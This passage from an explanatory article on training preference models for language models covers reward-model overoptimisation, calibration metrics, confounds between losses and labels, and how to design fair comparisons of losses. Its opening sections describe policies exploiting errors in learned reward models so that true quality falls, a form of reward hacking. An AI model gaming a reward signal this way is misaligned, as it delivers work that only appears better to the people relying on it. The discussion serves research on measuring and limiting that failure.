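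Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation cancels them. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the peak is 1.25 at $d=2.5$. Since picking the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, reaching that point takes about 1,400 answers. By $d=5$ the gold score has fallen back to zero.

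Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ well. Larger preference models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the team warns that this may depend on their settings.

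Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. When the learned score rises by 2 points, the gold score then rises by 1 point on average, so it would grow more slowly but never fall. The learned models must have made errors of another kind, for instance by rewarding features that accompany quality in ordinary answers but not in the unusual ones that heavy optimisation finds.

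*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO curve also fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, so overoptimisation occurs even without a separate preference model. Penalising length didn't reduce it and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues built their policies and preference models from the same GPT-3 family. The curves may look different when the families don't match, given how poorly Malik and colleagues' Llama-based models worked for training a Tulu policy.

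Gao and colleagues trained all their preference models with the pairwise loss, but the same experimental design could compare losses. With a better loss, the gold score would peak higher or fall more slowly. However, a gold model that gives each answer a single score can't produce disagreement or cyclic preferences, so this test can't show whether a loss models either of them well. Testing that would require several gold models with different values.

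### What accuracy can't measure

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while many alternatives promise something other than a better order. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Three preference models that give A a 51%, 70% and 99% chance have the same accuracy, but other measures tell them apart:

| Predicted chance of A | Accuracy | Brier score | Average pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
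| 51% | 70% | 0.246 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.294 | 1.39 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The Brier score and the pairwise loss on new data both test *calibration*, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a single number can fix general overconfidence, so a fair comparison should first fit that number for each model on separate data, much as Gao and colleagues did.

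Calibration on a benchmark may not last once the policy changes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described a check for this. The team had crowdworkers compare successive versions of a policy, turned their choices into Elo ratings, and compared these with the ratings the preference model predicted.

Good calibration still doesn't show that a model has learned preference strength, because nearly everyone may agree on something trivial. Each claim needs its own labels and its own measure:

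| Claimed advantage | Labels needed for the test | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how often people choose each answer | Several people's choices on each pair | Brier score or pairwise loss |
| Predicts how much better an answer is | Payments, or judgements of which of two improvements matters more | Correlation with payments, or share of improvements ranked correctly |
| Represents disagreement | Many choices per person, some of them repeated | Accuracy for each person or group, including the worst |
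| Represents cycles | Repeated choices on all three pairs among three answers | Pairwise loss on new choices |
| Has a meaningful zero | A verdict of acceptable or unacceptable on each answer | How well one cut-off works across all prompts |

Existing benchmarks cover little of this. Frick and colleagues test how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers, but they first rescale the scores within each prompt, which removes any zero point shared across prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a preference model can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its benchmark scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with the quality of the answers produced by best-of-$n$ selection and by PPO.

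### Separating the loss from the labels

A new loss often comes with richer labels, so if it performs better, either the loss or the labels could be the reason. In Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, for example, their method received the exact score difference for every pair, while DPO received only the winner.

A developer can separate the effect of the new loss's form from the effect of the information in the grades by training a third model with the new loss, keeping every winner but shuffling the grades at random between pairs. Suppose the model trained with the pairwise loss scores 80% on a test, the model trained with the new loss on shuffled grades scores 82%, and the model trained with the new loss on real grades scores 83%. Then two of the three points gained come from the form of the loss and one from the information in the grades.

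If the extra information is several votes per pair, the pairwise loss can use it too. The average loss over seven votes for A and three for B equals the loss for a soft label of 0.7. A method that uses the share of votes should therefore be compared with the pairwise loss trained on every vote, rather than only on the majority's choice.

Richer labels also cost more, so a fair comparison gives each objective the same annotation budget. If stating a payment takes 10% longer than choosing between two options, the pairwise loss should be trained on 10% more pairs. If a method needs four annotators per pair, the pairwise loss could be trained on four times as many pairs for the same money.

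Better labels can matter more than a better loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used the plain pairwise loss on 26 million carefully selected pairs (its best version adds pairs whose labels the team had reversed). In one of the team's experiments, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a preference model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 74.2 when annotators also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants.

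The team also compared published preference models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every model with a modified loss had a lower average score than the team's own earlier model. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the team doesn't claim that the result holds for other base models.

### A fair test

A fair test starts by giving each loss the same pairs, base model and tuning budget. When Malik and colleagues trained one base model on one dataset with the pairwise loss, changing only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data moved its RewardBench 2 score between 49.8 and 63.5, so a new loss could easily beat a badly tuned baseline. A loss that gets more runs also has more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average.

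A comparison needs several random seeds for the same reason. With that much variation, it takes about 16 runs of each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Most comparisons between losses in the literature use one run or a handful.

The next step is to train policies on each preference model, including at least one policy from a different model family. The training algorithm must be able to use the information the new loss adds. DPO on ranked answers and GRPO in groups of two both discard the size of the score differences, so neither could show the value of learning preference strength. The weight of the KL penalty must be tuned separately for each preference model because their scores differ in scale.

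People who didn't supply the training labels should then compare the policies' answers to new prompts, without knowing which policy produced which answer. An AI judge is cheaper, but if it also labelled the training data, it will favour the policy that best learned its preferences. Small differences take many votes to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52% between two policies requires about 4,900 votes, whereas Frick and colleagues had about 190 for each pair.

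Even human win rates aren't enough to show that a loss captures preference strength, because they count every win equally. Zhang and Ranganath defend win rate as the right measure for data that contain only comparisons. To test for strength, judges would also have to say how strong each preference is.

Finally, the test should optimize against each preference model until it fails. Developers can pick the best of thousands of answers, or keep training well past the point where people's ratings peak, and have people judge the results at several points along the way. Reporting the whole curve would show whether a new loss raises the peak, delays the fall or does neither. No published comparison of losses seems to meet all of these conditions, probably because of the cost. Developers can reduce that cost by first using a gold model to rule out weak losses, then collecting human votes only for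 the few that remain.
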